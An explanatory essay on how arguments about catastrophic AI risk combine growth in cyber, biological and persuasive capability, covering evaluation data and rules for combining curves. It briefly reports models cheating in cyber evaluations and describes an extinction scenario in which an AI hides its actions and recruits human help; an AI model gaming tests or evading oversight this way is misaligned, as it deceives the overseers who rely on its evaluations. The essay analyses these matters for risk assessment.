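# How growth in biological, cyber and persuasive capability is combined in arguments about catastrophic risk

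## The argument and the terms it uses

Warnings about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on several trends at once. AI systems keep getting better at biology, breaking into computers and persuading people, and some writers conclude that the danger is growing faster than any one of these abilities. Each trend is a growth curve, a measured quantity plotted against time. A joint projection is a forecast that draws one conclusion from two or more growth curves. No standard model joins the three abilities, so anyone who makes a joint projection has to decide how the curves combine and how much capability it takes to cause a disaster. They often don't state these choices.

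Jacob Coxon made an argument of this kind on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon surpass humans and be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and gain power and resources in the real world. Coxon added that everyone had seen the progress in each of these domains and that it was not slowing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that the warning drew over 150 million views in two days.

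Coxon's list does not quite match the trio of biology, cyber and persuasion. It includes hacking explicitly, biology only as part of "any field", and acquiring power, an outcome to which persuasion might contribute.

### Five steps from trend to date

Arguments like Coxon's break into five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Measure a trend in each domain. The test may track something easier than the dangerous task, or it may have run out of hard questions.
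2. Extend the trend. Growth may slow down or speed up, so a straight continuation can land too high or too low.
3. Combine the trends. A writer may multiply curves that ought to be added, or count one underlying cause several times over.
4. Convert the result into a chance of harm. The chain of events from capability to deaths may be missing, a gap that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies in much of the discussion of AI risk.
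5. Name a date or a threshold. A single date hides the whole spread of dates that the earlier steps allow.

Coxon's posts touch on all five steps, mostly by assertion. He appeals to progress that everyone has seen (step one) and says that it continues (step two). He imagines one kind of system with every ability (step three), which could kill everyone (step four) by 2030 or so (step five). He gives no curve, no rule for combining curves and no probability, though a resignation post wouldn't normally include a derivation. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, called the message vague and short of proof, but she was mostly complaining about the lack of evidence of misconduct at the companies.

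Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a much longer version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. If this exponential improvement continues, he writes, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He adds that continued improvement at this rate "is not certain" but is supported by a ten-year track record. His threshold is "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies.

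Amodei fills in the first two steps and part of the fifth, but he gives a date only for a level of capability. He moves from that capability to harm through a thought experiment, in which a national security advisor has to assess a new country of 50 million geniuses, and he says he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Because the essay discusses both capability and harm, a reader can easily mistake the date he gives for a predicted date of catastrophe.

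### Growth, and how charts show it

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. A common example in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21. If it instead grew by one hour every seven months, it would reach four hours after 21 months.

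Seven months is roughly the real figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator that devised the measure, gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record. Doubling time is one way to state the speed of exponential growth, and the continuous growth rate is the other. They convert by a simple formula:

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

A doubling time of seven months means a growth rate of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 7, or about 9.9% a month. Compounded continuously over a year, that multiplies the time horizon by 3.3. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* does the same conversion, then repeats it for models released from 2024 on, whose horizons doubled about every 3.5 months, and gets a yearly multiple above ten. Halving the doubling time doubles the growth rate but squares the yearly multiple, so modest disagreements about doubling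 time lead to large ones about future time horizons. Rounding also matters a little, since a doubling time of 196 days gives a factor of 3.6 a year and seven full months gives 3.3.

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near zero for most of its length and then rises steeply, so the early years are hard to read. A logarithmic scale makes them readable by giving equal space to equal ratios, so the gap between 1 minute and 10 minutes is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate.

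Forecasts that extend a trend in AI capability depend on which period the trend is fitted to. Dror Poleg publishes a logarithmic chart of METR's time-horizon estimates for 26 models, which gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole record and about 129 days since 2023. Two years of further growth would multiply the time horizon by 15 at the slower rate and by 50 at the faster one. Recent experience favours the faster rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes starting from a model with a horizon of about five hours, which the 2019–2025 trend implied would grow to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher already found the ones for software engineering much too conservative.

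There is also a dispute about how much of the trend line's straightness comes from METR's method. METR assumes that a model's success rate falls along a smooth logistic curve as tasks get longer, and it estimates the model's horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, under this assumption, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the line. It also says that METR mostly tests models it expects to push the frontier, on the kinds of tasks developers are trying to improve. These are fair reasons to doubt that growth is as regular as it looks, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is happening, since a model must still solve more of the tasks for its estimated horizon to grow.

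Saturation is the flattening of a curve as it nears a limit. Sometimes the limit is in the world. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish, when the curve at best bends into an S. This is hard to see coming. Suppose a colony starts at 1 unit, at first doubles every hour, and has room for 1,000 units. After five hours, it measures 31 units on the standard S-curve, compared with 32 under unlimited growth, a difference too small for ordinary measurements to detect. After ten hours the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. The essay is right that every exponential ends somewhere, but this doesn't help much with forecasting, because the danger depends on whether the limit lies below or above the dangerous level.

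The limit can also be in the test. A student's score on a 100-question exam cannot rise above 100 correct answers, however much the student goes on learning. METR's task set has been approaching this limit. When a model passes nearly every task, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and the estimate starts to depend on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. At a doubling time of 196 days, a 20% cut amounts to about two months of progress, so such an error matters more for a claim about what one model can do than for a claim about which year a threshold falls in.

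### From conditions to chances

A conjunctive risk requires all of its conditions to hold, while a disjunctive risk requires only one. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one holds is 15 in 16. The same four conditions can therefore make a harm unlikely or very likely, depending on whether they are joined by "and" or "or".

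Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a conjunctive case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His three-person team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, by looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They judged extinction immensely hard to bring about but possible. They concluded that an AI system needs all four of the following to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human support.

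The fourth requirement comes from the severity of the harm, because killing the last survivors takes further action after society has begun to collapse. A catastrophe that killed many millions without causing extinction might need fewer conditions. The team ruled out nuclear weapons as a route to extinction but left open two others, disease and extremely potent greenhouse gases. The risk is therefore conjunctive within each route, since every requirement must be met, and disjunctive between them, since either route would be enough. A writer can make the same analysis sound reassuring by mentioning only the first of these points, or alarming by mentioning only the second.

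The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that at least one catastrophe has happened by a given date. The hazard rate can fall, for instance because defences improve, but the cumulative probability can only rise or stay level as the date moves further out. Forlini reports that Anthropic's head of alignment, when endorsing Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a cumulative probability, so it is equally consistent with a small, steady hazard every year and with almost no hazard for eight years followed by a high one in the last two.

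### Three claims that look alike

People who list several alarming trends together may mean quite different things by it.

Writers who cite growth in more than one capability may mean that several dangers are growing side by side. Amodei makes this claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that frontier models already pose serious cyber risks, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". Each risk could arrive without the others, so separate evidence of growth in each capability is enough to support the claim, and removing one danger leaves the rest in place.

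Or they may mean that one danger needs several capabilities. Vermeer's extinction scenarios have this form, and so does a passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* where Amodei attributes existential danger to a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability. In such arguments, the capability that is improving most slowly deserves the most attention. Even great progress in hacking adds little to the danger if another required ability has not improved, and blocking any one requirement prevents the harm.

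The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the familiar formula of risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and observes that AI may raise all three at once. Multiplying the factors implies that all of them are needed, since a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. But the factors are the attackers' intentions and capabilities, the weakness of the target and the size of the harm. Skill in biology, hacking and persuasion could all fall under threat. The formula therefore does not justify multiplying those three skills together, and it can blur the difference between skills that are all needed and skills that combine in other ways. The right rule for combining them depends on the scenario.

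The remaining possibility is that the capabilities speed each other up, so that the level of one affects how fast another grows. This is called coupling. In most versions of the argument, the acceleration comes through AI research itself. Amodei's legislative proposal would require testing in four areas, one of which is automated research and development, included because it "could accelerate these other risks". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade and bring a wide range of challenges with it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) grants that it is natural to expect superintelligence in every domain soon after AI research is automated, and calls this almost the default story of AI progress. He rejects it because he thinks automating research is not sufficient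 for superintelligence.

Separate growth curves cannot settle that disagreement. Two capabilities can improve together for years because both rely on the same computing power, even if neither helps the other. Evidence for coupling has to show that one capability grew faster *because* another had reached a certain level.

Coxon mixes these claims in his warning. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he resigned over recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI that automatically improves its own capabilities. That is a claim about acceleration. His evidence is progress in each domain, which supports the claim that the dangers are growing side by side but would look much the same whether or not the domains were speeding each other up.

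## What the biology, cyber and persuasion curves measure

An argument like Coxon's starts with a trend in each domain, but the trends are measured in different units. Evaluators measure hacking in hours of expert work, biology mostly in test scores relative to specialists', and persuasion in percentage points of opinion change. Only the hacking measure has a doubling time. Each measure also stops being informative above some level of ability, and the best models have already reached that level in hacking.

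Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government established in 2023 to test advanced AI systems.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking, and describes how most fully in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In each self-contained task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. To set the task lengths, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI defines a model's horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, instead of the usual 50%. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable model at each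 date.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, whether it required 50% or 80% success. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, gives 8 months as an upper bound. By February 2026 AISI had an estimate of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model changes that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

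Other researchers have run the same kind of analysis on other tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate from five existing benchmarks, which gave a doubling time of about 5 months and a horizon of only 6 minutes at 50% success. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, brought in ten professional security experts for a later study. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. By the time of that study, the best models had a horizon of about three hours. AISI also recalculated METR's software results at 80% success for comparison.

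| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Peters, June 2025 | to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3× |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR software tasks, in AISI | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

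The estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, at 4.2 to 5.7 months, even though the teams used different tasks and success rates. Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of period. An exponential therefore describes the recent record reasonably well, at a higher growth rate than before.

The token cap complicates this, because it affects the slope of the curve as well as its height. Older models gained little from a bigger budget, since they lost track of what they were doing and got stuck. That changed around November 2025, when AISI and the security firm Irregular found recent models making productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A fixed cap holds back the new models much more than the old ones, so it flattens the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts a number on the effect: for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million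 tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A growth rate 60% higher would turn a doubling time of 4.7 months into 2.9 months, and a yearly multiple of about 6 into about 17. (The 4.7-month figure covers a somewhat longer period, so the conversion is only a rough guide.)

The right token budget depends on how much an attacker would be willing to spend. In a recent AISI test of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, the standard cap of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6 per task. A serious criminal group could afford more, so the capped curve is better for comparing models than for judging what an attacker could do with one.

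But AISI has a good reason to keep the cap. Without it, the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. The suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none above twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. With so few failures, the upper error bars become enormous. At 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate for the current frontier rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so the estimate would be an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

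METR's software curve has the same problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. METR's fitting rule, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) adopts for its own projection, excludes models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This keeps bad estimates out of the fit but also stops the strongest models from influencing the trend.

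In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also questions the unit, arguing that human task time carries over badly to real work because a computer can score every METR task automatically and none involves dealing with other agents. An attacker normally has to deal with defenders. AISI concedes that models fail at some things humans do quickly and manage others that humans find hard. According to its list of publications, AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating could inflate scores, so not every known error makes the models look weaker than they are.

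When models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators build a harder one. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must break into over many steps. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

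Zero Energy, a much harder range with no deliberately planted way in, was solved sooner than its builders expected. They spent five months on it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

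Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about these runs: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how the models would do against a defended company. Still, its forecasts in this domain have so far been too low. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards.

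However, a pass or fail on a range can't extend the time-horizon curve. Results on Zero Energy go from 0% to 100% between models, and nobody can fit a doubling time to that. Irregular's tests give more gradual results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% on those labelled Easy by Irregular, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the test can still measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, which may be chance but would also be expected if human labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

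### Biology scores and laboratory trials

Biological capability has no unit like the hour, so AISI scored models relative to experts. For its Trends Report, it wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists, mostly people with PhDs, scored 38%. Models scored 40% below that baseline (−0.4) in 2022, and by 2025 the best scored 60% above it (+0.6). In raw scores, that is a rise from about 23% to about 61%.

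This is a large gain, but it has no doubling time. Going from 23% to 61% takes 1.4 doublings, and one more would require a score of 122%. The relative score has a less obvious ceiling. If experts score 38%, a perfect test result gives a relative score of +1.63, which no later model can beat. The gap between models and experts has no doubling time either, because it starts below zero and crosses it. Even after that, a lead that grew from 1% to 2% would have doubled but would still be trivial.

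Converting scores into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, would remove the ceiling, because odds can grow without limit. By that measure the models improved about fivefold, but the figure depends on this particular set of questions. If AISI replaced a third of them with harder ones, the odds and their growth rate would both change, and nothing outside the test would show which version was right. An hour of expert work also has problems as a unit, but it refers to something outside the test.

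The best systems are also close to the maximum score on some of the biology tests. On questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, human experts score 44% and the best systems do almost 90% better, or about 84%. A model that was twice as useful in a laboratory could score at most 16 percentage points higher.

Biosecurity researchers care less about marks than about uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's success at a task. AISI had non-experts write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds that a participant wrote a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a frontier model than with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds, the share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor, which depends on how many succeeded with the internet alone. If 10% of the internet group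 had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82%, or 1.6 times as many.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with access to large language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

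Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether the advantage seen in on-screen tests carries over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked on their own in a real laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

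The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Across all participants, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant on any single task, although the AI group did better on four of the five. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

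With nine completions in total, the trial had little power to detect an effect on its main outcome. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

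So AI probably helped these novices somewhat, but much less than the screen-based studies suggested. The participants' own accounts fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group grew less confident over the eight weeks that the models were helping. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on exact sequence analysis. AISI reports more positive results from its own internal studies, in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success in the cell-growing task.

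The models in the trial are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the 1.4 figure may no longer hold. The trial gives only one data point, and a growth curve for laboratory uplift would require repeating it with newer models under the same conditions. A steep biology curve drawn today almost certainly shows test scores rather than laboratory uplift.

### Persuasion and computing power

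Of the three domains, persuasion is the one where the measured curve looks least like the one in the warnings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which AISI co-led, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a particular view, then rated the statements again. The 707 issues were split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. In the average condition it was 9.4 percentage points. In a follow-up on one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

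The models' training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, varied by a factor of more than 10,000. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Hackenburg and colleagues call their measure effective compute, but their figures for open models equal plain training compute, with no adjustment for better algorithms.

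A fixed gain per tenfold increase means that persuasion follows the logarithm of compute:

persuasion = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Suppose that compute grows exponentially, multiplying by ten every T years. Its logarithm then rises by exactly 1 every T years, so after t years

persuasion = starting level + 1.59 × t ÷ T

Persuasion rises with the logarithm of compute, so exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in persuasion. If compute grows tenfold every two years, persuasion gains about 0.8 points a year. Doubling the 9.4-point average would take 5.9 tenfold increases, or nearly a millionfold more compute, which would take about 12 years at that pace. A curve with a doubling time of 4.7 months would double about 30 times over the same period. The phrase "exponential growth in AI" may therefore be accurate for compute but wrong for persuasion.

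The straight line leaves out a lot, mainly post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after the main training run. OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.19 points the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the link between compute and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from zero.

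Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a participant's mind most, and the system sent that one. This added 2.32 points for open models. It took a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models from the large companies gained only 0.63 points on average. So a better method can make models suddenly more persuasive even if compute hasn't grown, and these gains need not be confined to the companies with the most compute.

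Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. Including many factual claims in a conversation worked much better, though the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more false claims. The researchers estimate that a system combining the best of every method would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Both effects are large for political persuasion.

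The upper limit of this test is harder to identify. A 100-point opinion scale has a ceiling, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. They think attention may be the tighter constraint. Their participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, while people outside a survey may not want to discuss policy with an AI at all. The test also measures only one kind of persuasion. The extinction scenarios that Vermeer's team studied require an AI that can get people to help it and can hide what it is doing, and a short conversation about a political issue is weak evidence about either ability.

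### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some capabilities don't appear on any of these curves until models already have them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency had already called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

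AISI's narrow suite does test cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but its tasks are exercises with solutions, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours. The vertical axis of a time-horizon chart shows how long tasks take humans, so a weakness that nobody has found can't be plotted on it. The longest time anyone has spent looking could serve as a lower bound, but that isn't enough to estimate when models will find the weakness. A model's own working time can't be used instead, because the axis is in human hours.

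An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme still under evaluation as a possible standard, and the other worked against a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours. A careful reader could have concluded then that attacks on cryptography in real use had become more likely, but not whether such attacks were months or decades away.

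The models' mathematical skill may well have grown smoothly, but the result changed abruptly, because an attack on a cipher gives an attacker little until it fully works, and then it can expose everything the cipher protects. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't yet tell how gradual the progress was. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, and have brought that forward to the first half of 2027.

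## Rules for combining growth curves

Measures of cyber, biological and persuasive capability use different units and grow in different ways, so a single forecast from all of them depends on a combination rule, the formula that turns several curves into one quantity. A forecaster can add the curves, multiply them, or use only the smallest or the largest. Two forecasters who agree on every curve can still disagree by a decade about when the danger arrives if they use different rules.

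In a made-up example, three capabilities all start at 1. The fast curve doubles every 4 months, the medium curve every 8 and the slow curve every 24. After 24 months they are at 64, 8 and 2.

| Rule | Level after 24 months | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 74 | approaches 4 months (the fast curve) |
| Product | 1,024 | 2.4 months |
| Smallest | 2 | 24 months (the slow curve) |
| Largest | 64 | 4 months (the fast curve) |

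The sum's growth rate is the average of the three curves' growth rates, weighted by each curve's current share of the total. At the start the shares are equal, and the sum would double in 7.2 months at its current rate. By month 24 the fast curve makes up 64 of the 74 units, and the sum would double in 4.3 months. The sum's growth rate rises even though each curve's rate is constant, so someone who sees only the total could wrongly conclude that the capabilities are accelerating each other. Giving the slow curve more weight delays this effect. If a unit of the slow curve did 1,000 times as much harm as a unit of the fast one, the fast curve would take about four years to overtake it.

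In a product, the growth rates add:

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/24 = 10/24 doublings a month, or one doubling every 2.4 months

Multiplying growth curves is the basis for the claim that danger grows faster than any single trend, but some of the extra speed is an artefact of the multiplication. The product of three copies of the same curve doubles three times as fast as the original, even though it represents no new ability. Taking the cube root of the product corrects for this. In the example, the cube root doubles every 7.2 months, which is slower than the fast curve.

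Suppose that each capability becomes dangerous at 64. One curve reaches that level after 2 years. The product of the three curves reaches 64 cubed (262,144) after 3.6 years. All three curves have reached 64 only after 12 years.

At the middle date, 3.6 years, the fast curve is at about 1,783, the medium one at 42 and the slow one at 3.5. The medium and slow curves are still below their danger levels, and the product has passed its threshold only because the fast curve is so far above its own. A forecaster who multiplies the three abilities because they believe an attack needs all of them gets a date more than eight years too early.

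Multiplication has the practical advantage of working with curves in different units. Switching one curve from hours to minutes multiplies the product by 60 but doesn't change its growth rate. The other rules need a common scale. Dividing each curve by its own danger level would provide one, but that requires knowing the danger levels.

A slow trend matters much less when capabilities are multiplied than when the smallest one sets the limit. AISI's cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months, while persuasion would gain about 0.8 points a year on a base of 9.4 if computing power grew tenfold every two years. Multiplying the two shortens the doubling time only from 4.7 months to about 4.5. If the smallest capability sets the limit, a threat that required twice today's persuasiveness would be about 12 years away at that pace, however good the hacking became.

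### How far one capability can make up for another

Economists have a family of formulas that covers these rules and everything between them. They use it to describe how output depends on inputs such as labour and machines, and call it the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write out the version for two inputs. For three capabilities with equal weights it becomes:

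combined level = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + x₃^r) ÷ 3)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, users cut the amount they use of it, relative to the other, by σ%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula approaches the plain average of the three inputs as σ grows without limit, becomes the cube root of their product at σ = 1, and approaches the smallest input as σ approaches 0. It approaches the largest input only if r rises far above 1, outside the range that economists use.

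Here is the three-curve example again, with σ as the only thing that changes.

| σ | Equivalent rule | Level after 24 months | Reaches 64 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside the usual range | largest | 64 | 2 years |
| infinite | average | 24.7 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | | 16.7 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | cube root of the product | 10.1 | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | | 4.7 | 8.8 years |
| 0.3 | | 3.1 | 10.6 years |
| 0 | smallest | 2 | 12 years |

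Most of the delay comes as σ falls just below 1. Lowering σ from infinity to 1 adds about a year, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds another five. In the long run, the combined growth rate is the fastest curve's if σ is above 1, the average if σ is exactly 1, and the slowest curve's if σ is below 1. The most useful thing for a forecaster to learn about σ is therefore whether it is above or below 1.

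Economists who study automation often put the elasticity of substitution well below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume a value of 0.3 between the tasks that make up an economy. In the simplest version of their formula, if every task but one were done in infinite amounts, total output would equal the amount of the remaining task, which they call a weak link. When they simulate AI as a continuation of historical patterns, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, because people still do some of the tasks and improve slowly at them.

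### Tasks in which every step must succeed

A different kind of multiplication applies to a chain of steps. The economist Michael Kremer modelled production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If q is the chance that a worker does a task correctly, and mistakes are independent of each other, then:

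expected output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Small improvements at each step of a long task can greatly increase the chance of finishing it. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model with one try at each step would finish about 3% of the time if it had a 90% chance of passing each one, and about 72% of the time if it had a 99% chance. This may partly explain why success rates on long cyber tests jump from near zero to near 100% between one model and the next.

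The q's are probabilities, so none can rise above 1. In the O-ring product, unlike a product of growth curves, exceptional skill at one step therefore cannot make up for a poor chance at another. If two steps are certain to succeed and a third has a 5% chance, the whole chain has a 5% chance. As the other steps approach certainty, the O-ring product approaches the smallest q, which is the value the smallest rule gives.

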